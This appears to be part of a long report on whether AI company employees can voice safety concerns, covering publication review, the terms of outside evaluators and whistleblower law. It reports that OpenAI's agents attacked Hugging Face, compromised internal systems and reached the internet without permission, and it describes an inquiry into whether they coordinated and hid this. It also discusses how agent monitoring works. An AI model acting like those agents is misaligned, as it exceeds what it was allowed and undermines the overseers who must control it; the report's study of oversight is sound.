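xAI's absence is harder to interpret. thezvi calls it conspicuous, and the lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who says the company fired him over safety warnings may come to mind. But perhaps the organisers had few contacts there, or few of its staff agreed with the letter. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, joined Amodei and Altman in September in calling for slower development, according to TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). That should have made the subject safer for his employees.

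There is even less public evidence about Chinese companies. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a government-backed conference in Wuzhen that he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, largely because of the jobs it could replace. He was warning about AI in general, not criticising DeepSeek. We can't tell from the July letter how freely staff at Chinese companies can speak, because its signatories were petitioning the US government.

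### Evidence of silence

Almost a quarter of the people who signed the July letter by launch day kept their names off the public list. Six of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 letter on whistleblowing withheld theirs. The proportion has roughly halved, though the 2024 signatories asked for something their employers liked much less.

Fear of the employer is an obvious reason for anonymity, but some people may have wanted to avoid online abuse or attention. The OpenAI employee known online as Roon is listed under that pseudonym, and said the organisers had thought it "cooler" than the real name. The anonymous comments were no harsher than the signed ones. One Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the hacking abilities of frontier models. If anonymous signatories had mainly been afraid to criticise their companies, one might expect some of them to do so anonymously. Still, some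 may have held back because they didn't fully trust whoever ran the site.

Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Hubinger's reply confirms that people inside Anthropic are afraid, but it doesn't show that anyone has hidden the fear. The July letter at first seems softened, since it contains neither "extinction" nor "existential", although several signatories used equally strong words in their own comments.

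Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, said the letter played down the danger. It opened by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" but that this was not guaranteed. Soares replied that engineers who thought a bridge might well collapse would not begin by praising the better commutes it could bring. He guessed that company communications teams had fought over the wording. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, arguing that demanding the option to "stop" would have lost many signatories.

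Thousands of people have to compromise to write a letter together, and a text that suits both Hadfield and Carroll will sound milder than Carroll does. An executive who gives an interview alone doesn't have that excuse, but she may have others, such as genuine uncertainty or lawyers who worry about how investors will interpret her words. Coxon's claim is plausible, and he was in a position to know, but it rests mainly on his memory of private conversations.

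No representative survey of company staff is public, though one would be more useful than any of this evidence. The nearest substitute is a newer AI Impacts survey of AI researchers in general, which collected 1,489 responses in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. SMARTmania reports that the median estimate for extinction or a permanent, severe weakening of humanity was 10 per cent, and the average was 18 per cent. Nanda's and Hubinger's figures are therefore fairly ordinary for their field, although Hubinger's covers only the next ten years. However, only about a tenth of the researchers contacted replied, and worried ones may have been more willing to do so. It is also impossible to tell from the survey whether anyone who gave a high figure was afraid to repeat it at work.

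The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Karl Koch co-founded in Berlin, hears from some of the people who don't speak publicly. It began with research in early 2024 and consulted over a hundred insiders and governance researchers, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Since late 2024, its Third Opinion service has let insiders anonymously ask independent experts whether a worry is well founded before deciding what to do about it. The number of requests would be a poor measure of fear among staff, because it could also rise as they came to trust the service.

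After the October dismissals, several former OpenAI employees predicted that current staff would stay silent. One of them, Pamela Mishkin, wrote in a post that thezvi reproduces that the firings would have "a chilling effect on any employee dissent". thezvi also noticed that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people still at OpenAI had not commented. They might have been afraid, but they might also have known something about the alleged breach that outsiders did not, or have been unwilling to discuss colleagues in public. Mishkin and Wang no longer work at OpenAI, and an employee who felt the effect they describe would be among the least likely to say so.

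### Why a chilling effect is hard to measure

An engineer who posts nothing may be content, busy, loyal, convinced that posting is useless, or frightened, and outsiders can't tell which. Only silence caused by fear is evidence of a chilling effect. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's real views because of social pressure. People who do this mislead each other as well as outsiders. An alarmed employee whose colleagues seem calm may conclude that she is alone and hide her alarm, so that she seems calm to them too.

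Some signatories of the July letter had this problem in mind. John Schulman, now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Each signatory can see that the others are worried, and knows that the others see this too. This makes the next warning easier, but it also means a small change in how many people dare to speak could grow into a large one.

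Counting critical posts by OpenAI employees before and after the dismissals would not by itself show whether they discouraged the remaining staff from speaking out, because the company removed three of its most outspoken critics on the same day. If those three had written 30 per cent of the critical posts, the total would fall by 30 per cent even if everyone else posted as before. The count also depends on events, which change how much there is to criticise. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic and Google would help to correct for this, but if the dismissals also frightened employees there, the comparison would understate the effect.

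Social scientists use list experiments to ask questions that people are afraid to answer. Suppose a researcher randomly splits 200 OpenAI employees into two equal groups. The first group gets four harmless statements, and each person reports how many are true of her, without saying which. The second group gets the same four statements and a fifth, which says that she has kept quiet about a safety concern because she feared for her job. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, the difference suggests, without any individual having admitted it, that 30 per cent have kept quiet for this reason.

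This makes the estimate less precise. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in each group's answers, the standard error of the difference is √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14. The true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 2 and 58 per cent. With 1,000 people in each group the range would narrow to between 21 and 39 per cent, but the researcher would need answers from nearly a fifth of the people Trask counted at OpenAI. That would be difficult without the company's help, and staff might not trust a survey the company had helped with.

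An easier test is to compare the July list, which akrolsmir saved, with a later copy and count how many OpenAI employees have since removed their names or become anonymous. Some of these changes might reflect people leaving the company, and the test would miss everyone who never signed.

### Is talk of extinction marketing?

Critics of the AI companies suspect that warnings of extinction are a form of advertising. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. When Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI might soon improve itself, Fortune (2026) noted that the company was preparing for what could be one of the largest stock market listings in history, and that some observers wondered whether the warning was hype. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda"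 and wanting rules that would slow its rivals, an accusation Anthropic rejects.

Employees have an interest too, because many of them own shares. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, concedes in her frominside.ai interview that people should certainly distrust what she tells them, because the company pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. An anonymous Anthropic employee was more impatient with the suspicion, writing in a comment on the July letter that many people outside the companies still think the models' capabilities "might be marketing", while colleagues inside were debating whether AI would advance beyond their control in two years or in four.

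It is easier to judge whether people are sincere when they lose something by speaking. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, which makes little sense if he was trying to promote the company. Some warnings would also work better as advertisements than others. A claim that models will soon build their successors makes the company behind them look good, but a hospital or bank choosing a supplier would not want to hear Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

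The fear is also older than the products. More than a decade before OpenAI existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Most of the researchers in a survey like AI Impacts' have no financial stake in Anthropic, yet half of those who answered put the risk at 10 per cent or more. They may be wrong, but marketing is a poor explanation for their view.

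The charge that AI companies' warnings are advertising can be partly right even if every employee is sincere. Suppose a company lets its staff speak freely about superintelligence but fires anyone who reveals why last month's test went wrong. The public will hear a great deal about how powerful the technology may become and very little about how carelessly the company handles it now. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the frontier companies "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them. Employees' warnings are most useful when they include details outsiders can check, but employees are least free to share those details.

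## Who decides which research and outside findings are published?

The public gets most of its checkable details about a company's models from research papers by the company's staff and reports by outside evaluators. The company usually reads both before publication and can often change them.

### How publication review works

Publication review is how a company decides whether and in what form its researchers' papers are published. Procedures differ, but an author typically submits a draft some weeks before a conference deadline. Senior colleagues read it for quality. Lawyers look for trade secrets, inventions the company may want to patent, personal data, and remarks that could help someone suing the company. If the subject is sensitive, policy and public relations staff may read it too. The reviewers can approve the draft, ask for changes, delay it for some months or reject it.

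An author who disagrees can appeal to a more senior manager, but her employer normally owns the work and makes the final decision. She can take her name off the paper, which was one of the choices Google gave Timnit Gebru. If she resigns, her confidentiality agreement still covers the results, so to publish them she would have to repeat the study using public sources. Peer review is little help because journal reviewers see only the version the company approved and can't tell what it removed.

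Disputes over publication review are mostly about reviewers who object to a finding because it makes the company look bad. Few researchers object to review itself. Even Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI partly over its publication rules, accepted that a company needs some rules.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru left Google in December 2020, Reuters reported that the company had added a round of review for "sensitive topics" earlier that year. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before studying topics such as face analysis or categorizing people by race, gender or political affiliation. Its internal web pages also listed China, the oil industry and content recommendation systems as sensitive.

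Reuters found that reviewers had asked authors not to show Google's technology in a bad light in at least three papers. One paper was about recommendation systems, like the one that picks videos on YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though he added that this didn't mean hiding the real challenges. In the draft, the authors had warned that such systems could spread disinformation and unfair results. In the published version, they wrote instead that the systems could promote accurate information and fairness, and no longer mentioned Google's products.

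Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Its authors removed a passage on how this might violate copyright and European privacy law, but kept the finding. A company has a fair reason to stop its engineers from giving legal opinions that might be used against it in court. The change to the recommendation paper is much harder to defend, because it turned a warning into something close to an advertisement.

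Google declined to comment on the report. In February 2021 its head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that the review "is and was confusing" and asked a research director to clarify the rules. Another executive said most papers would need no extra vetting.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025

The *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former researchers, reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months before publication, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. Some of the researchers said the company was also reluctant to publish work that made its Gemini models look worse than a competitor's. DeepMind said it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish, and that it still released hundreds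 of papers a year.

A six-month wait protects a commercial lead, and the public eventually gets the result. Holding back unflattering comparisons does more damage, even if every published paper is accurate. For example, a company's researchers might compare its model with a rival's in ten studies and find that their own does worse in five. If reviewers block four of those five, readers will see six studies, and the company's model will do better in five of them.

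Four people told *Wired* that OpenAI had grown wary of publishing work on the harm AI might do to the economy. The magazine reported in December 2025 that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left in the preceding months. One of them, Tom Cunningham, who went on to METR, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered in a memo that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, as the company putting AI into the world, also had to build solutions. A spokesman said that the team's work was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits.

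Kwon's reply reasonably describes what a company is for. But he also concedes much of Cunningham's point, since a university economist can publish research on a problem before finding a solution. Outsiders would need to see the unpublished drafts to judge how much OpenAI let this view of its purpose affect which papers it published.

### What outside evaluators agree to

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that examines a company's models or records. The company can't fire the evaluator's staff, but they need its permission to do this work. METR's *Featured Research*, a list of the nonprofit's work, marks nearly all the risk assessments as partnerships with a developer. The exceptions are three evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone could download. METR takes no payment for these assessments, but it accepts free access and computing credits from companies.

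Outside evaluators' access to AI models comes with conditions. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its June report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Approval by communications staff is more worrying than approval by lawyers, because a communications team's job is to protect the company's image.

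The cuts may be minor. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said the omissions had not affected the conclusions. METR now opens some reports with a "redaction summary statement" on whether a company removed anything important. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR's pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has one statement covering all four companies.

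Such a statement covers only what the evaluator saw. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time, which makes their results less reliable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining "appropriate". Readers may also be unable to check evidence that the evaluator did see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined a report by Anthropic, had no contested redactions, but Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished tests and a staff survey. METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

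### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

A week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth. The next day, 29 July, METR and Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI for their own inquiry.

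Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out those terms in unusual detail. OpenAI first offered two days at its offices, then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they reported gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board and gave them 1,196 more transcripts, some of them duplicates. They also received over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

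The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to that model. The investigators could not read everything they were given, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the attacking agents, for most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and tended to describe the agents' conduct too kindly. OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth roughly $400,000.

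OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled ones in METR's proposal. Those six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, but its answer could shift some blame to the test's designers. The terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had investigated.

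OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert on 27 June, within that period, but none of the seven questions covered why they let the test continue. The inquiry could therefore explain the agents' actions, but it included almost nothing about what managers had done.

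OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. It could remove any other non-public information, which meant nearly everything in a report based on internal records. It allowed no more than thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also cut some details about how the main model was trained and used. Both sides tried to agree on wording to show readers where the cuts were. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators revised it for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

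Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they had been "consciously aware" that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They said this had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. This pressure required no threat, and a right to publish freely would not have removed it, because they feared that outsiders would be excluded from later inquiries.

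Some of the findings were still unwelcome to OpenAI. They contradicted the company's first account of why the agents attacked and made public that about 700 of them had joined in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, released the same day, mentions that the assessment by METR and Redwood informed the company's own analysis. The two nonprofits had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit.

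### The arrangements of autumn 2026

In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring evaluators inside their companies. Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports on 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. The account comes from two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

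Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. But Reuters saw a contract, of a type already in use, that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers everything the evaluator learns inside the company, such a clause lets the company block publication of any of it.

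Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and Reuters describes them in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A week later, METR and Redwood published a summary of a pilot in which they tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times covered this in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The table also includes OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research, and thezvi quotes its terms.

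| | OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood | Anthropic's deal with METR | OpenAI's agreement with Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 21 July to 11 August | Announced 15 October | Announced 16 November, for four months |
| People | One from each organisation, escorted on site | Six METR staff with office space | A team of six |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
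| Off limits | Not published in full | Model architectures, customer data and legally privileged material | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Public report | A broad summary of a 61-page private report | METR's findings, with no veto for Anthropic | Two reports |
| Redactions | OpenAI could make them, and the evaluators could not independently disclose them | Narrowly defined, and METR can question them publicly | Not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain their effect |

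Anthropic's terms are clearly better for METR than those of OpenAI's pilot, but the comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI because its pilot ended a month before either chief executive made any promises. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness next time.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are a better guide to what it now accepts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data. METR may set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second assessment, of the monitoring system, still depends on agreement about its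 scope.

The other three evaluators face different limits. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. Goodfire is working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule keeps gossip out of the report, but how well it works depends on Apollo's access to the logs.

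Critics compared these arrangements with Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to the American public broadcaster NPR. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the individual members of an evaluator's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection. thezvi noted a larger gap, which is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

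Anthropic gives evaluators other than METR less freedom. It is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report, starts in the lowest tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review, so SecureBio's promotion depends on the company it is judging.

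### Trade secrets against unwelcome results

The companies worry most that an evaluator's staff will take secrets to a rival. This is plausible because METR works with several competitors and researchers change jobs often. Evaluators' systems can also be easier to break into than the companies' own. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

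These risks justify supervised devices, vetting and limits on what evaluators can take out of the building. They are a weaker reason to control a report's tone, because changing the emphasis protects no secret. Some precautions would also hinder the inquiry. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having employees watch evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Staff would speak less freely in front of a colleague sent to observe. If METR had to assign separate people to each company, nobody could compare the companies' practices at first hand.

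The hardest conflict is over architectures, which can be both trade secrets and safety evidence. METR can still test whether the reasoning of models Anthropic gives it is readable, but it can't easily warn that a planned design will make the reasoning harder to read. One compromise would be to let one or two evaluators, barred from working for rivals for a year, read the design and publish only their judgement of whether it will have that effect.

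### Terms that would protect an evaluator

More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have asked in an open letter for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

The evaluator should own the text. The company could request cuts only on listed grounds, such as trade secrets, unfixed security flaws and personal data, and only within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks. Without a deadline, a company can block a report by never finishing its review. The evaluator should be free to mark every cut and say whether it weakens a conclusion. If the two sides disagree, a neutral expert who has seen the secret material could decide. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have agreed to that.

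Limits on an evaluation's scope should be treated the same way as redactions. A company that can't delete a finding can still prevent it by refusing to let the evaluator investigate the question, so the evaluator should be able to publish the questions it asked to investigate and the company's reason for each refusal. Wijk and colleagues did part of this by listing what their inquiry left out.

Employees need protection as well. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI disputes his account of the dismissal. He told the *Wall Street Journal* (in an article republished by Hindustan Times) that his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. A contract could let staff approach the evaluator in private and forbid the company from asking who did. It could also name the approved channels, so that employees know whether a message on Signal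 is a breach.

Finally, the arrangement should last long enough that a critical report doesn't end it. Apollo's work at OpenAI runs for four months and Transluce's first assessment for six weeks, so both will soon depend on OpenAI for an extension or a new contract. A term of two or three years, which the company could end early only for a proven breach of security, would let an evaluator publish its worst finding in the first month and continue its work.

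## What do the law and company policies protect?

A private employer in the United States can usually dismiss an employee for what she says in public. The First Amendment restrains the government, not companies, and most American employment is "at will", so either side can end it for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid dismissing an employee for making a protected disclosure. A disclosure is protected only if the law covers both its content and its recipient, and the employee reasonably believes it is true.

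The law often doesn't protect employees who warn about AI, because of what they report and whom they tell. Most American laws for private-sector staff protect reports of illegal acts, and building a system that might escape human control is not in itself illegal. The laws are also written for reports to a regulator, the police or a manager, whereas Leike and Coxon told the public.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model could break out of its test and attack another company, and who told a government body. It concludes that it is unclear whether any law would have protected her. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only if they are government employees. New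 York gives private-sector staff similar protection. California's general whistleblower law, which applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, protects employees only if they report a suspected breach of a law or regulation.

Congress has usually passed whistleblower protections one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* dates this approach to nuclear energy in 1978, and airlines followed in 2000. AI does not yet have its own federal whistleblower law.

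### Securities law and the complaint about OpenAI

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. Its Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, prohibits any action to impede someone from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. The SEC did not have to show that anyone had kept quiet as a result.

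In July 2024 the *Washington Post* published a letter from anonymous whistleblowers complaining to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. They alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to waive any reward for whistleblowing. They asked the SEC to inspect all the agreements and fine OpenAI for each improper one. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

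The exit agreement OpenAI used until May 2024 covered statements to "any third party". That wording fits the first allegation, although an exception elsewhere in the exit papers would rebut it. The SEC investigates in private and can close a case without telling anyone, so the lack of an announcement would not mean that it had cleared OpenAI.

Even if the complainants had won everything they asked for, they would have secured only the right to tell the SEC about securities violations. A safety concern becomes a securities matter when the company has misled its investors. For example, a company might tell investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, when an engineer knows that it skipped the tests. If the company never made that claim, the engineer has nothing to report to the SEC, even if the model is very dangerous.

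An engineer's protection also depends on whom she tells first. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. If she tells her manager and is fired before she goes to the SEC, the act does not protect her. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports at publicly traded companies such as Google and Meta. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that Sarbanes-Oxley covers breaches of SEC rules as well as fraud. This part of the act would cover employees of a private company such as OpenAI only if the company listed its shares.

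### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. It bars them from punishing certain employees for reporting specific kinds of concerns, or using contracts to stop them from doing so.

The first is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the act lists, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

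Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high. It does make some cases hard to argue. An OpenAI employee who noticed in May 2026 that agents were reaching the internet without permission had seen no deaths and little damage. She would have had to argue that she reasonably believed a later escape could be thousands of times worse, and OpenAI's lawyers would have called that speculation.

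But the employee can also report that the developer has broken SB 53, and no minimum number of deaths applies to such a report. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. If a company's framework says that staff will stop a test when an agent escapes, and they let the test continue, the company has probably broken the law. This protects employees less if the company wrote a vague framework, because a vague framework is hard to breach.

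SB 53's special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team qualifies, but an engineer who trains models, as Coxon did, may not, even if she sees the danger first. California's general whistleblower law could still protect her if she suspected a violation of SB 53 or another statute, but not if she had only seen something dangerous. The special protection also excludes contractors.

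A covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her managers, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. If she sues, she must show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the report. This demanding standard would have changed the argument over whether the companies' stated reasons were pretexts in several of the dismissals at Google and OpenAI, if the employees had made qualifying reports.

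### The European Union and Britain

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. The EU's AI Act extended the directive to cover breaches of the act itself from 2 August 2026. The act's duties for general-purpose models had started a year earlier, so people who reported breaches of those duties in the meantime had no clear protection under the directive. The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for such reports in November 2025.

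The directive, like most American law, protects only reports of legal breaches. But in the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of human control, and to report serious incidents. An engineer who believes that her company is ignoring such a risk can therefore report it as a breach. The directive also covers acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without plainly breaking it.

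It protects more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and colleagues who help with a report. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, courts presume the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove otherwise.

The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. The employee must normally have gone to the authorities first and received no adequate response within three months, or six in complicated cases. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. This wording suits warnings about extinction well, though people could dispute how soon the danger would have to arrive to count as "imminent".

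Most people who build frontier models work in California and London, where the directive does not apply. An employee in San Francisco could send a tip to the AI Office, but she would struggle to use European law to challenge a dismissal under a Californian contract.

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 gives Google DeepMind's London staff some protection. It covers information that tends to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", even if nobody has broken a law. A worker may tell her employer or a regulator the government has listed for the subject. She may tell the press or the public only under stricter conditions: she must not act for personal gain, she must usually have raised the matter already or fear retaliation or a cover-up, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. The act voids any contract term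 that would prevent a protected disclosure. A worker dismissed for making one can apply within seven days for an order that continues her pay until the tribunal decides her case.

British law therefore already protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, including some warnings made in public. No court is known to have applied that protection to a warning about losing control of AI, and a judge might find it harder to assess a danger to all humanity at an unknown date than the danger from a faulty gas boiler.

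### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S.1792, on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI;
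- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

The second item matters most because it covers dangers that break no law. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, lists it first among the bill's merits and judges that the bill meets almost all the criteria LawAI had set for such a law. The third item almost exactly describes the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign theft.

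The employee only has to reasonably believe that what she reports meets one of these descriptions. She may tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or someone else who works for the company and has authority to investigate or act. Aschenbrenner sent his memo to board members, and a court would have to decide whether an outside director "works for" the company. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, so an employee who copied files illegally to prove her point might lose its protection.

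The ban on retaliation also covers former employees. If a company excluded a former employee from a share sale because she had testified to Congress, she could argue that the company had broken the law.

An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not decide within 180 days, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Her employer could not use a contract to take these rights away or to force her into arbitration first. Arbitration hearings are private, so this clause also matters to the public.

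Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill proposes a six-year limit for claims. That figure may mislead employees because it applies to the lawsuit. They must first file a complaint with the Labor Department, and for that step the bill uses the procedure in the airline whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days. On a plain reading, someone who waited four months to see a lawyer could lose the right to sue.

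### What the bill leaves out

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed critique of the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, though they want Congress to pass it with amendments. They wrote for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank.

They would start by deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond". The law for government employees has no such condition. The condition requires an employee to show both that a danger exists and that her company handled it badly, and nobody knows what an appropriate response is. The company can point to any response as a defence. OpenAI, for instance, could have said of the summer of 2026 that it had a monitoring tool and staff on call, and that the tool raised an alert. The condition has a purpose. Almost everyone at a frontier company works on something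 that might be dangerous, so without the condition, a routine report about a risk the company was already fixing could count as whistleblowing. But the reasonable-belief standard and the word "substantial" already exclude many of those reports.

The bill also covers violations of federal law only, although states have passed most of the rules on frontier AI. To be protected, an employee who told a federal agency that her company had broken SB 53 would need to show a substantial danger as well.

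The bill also leaves a gap for outside evaluators, because it only protects people from an employer who pays them. METR does its risk assessments unpaid, so a METR researcher who found that a company had misreported its test results would have no claim against that company if it cut off her access. Gitau and colleagues propose extending protection to anyone who receives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

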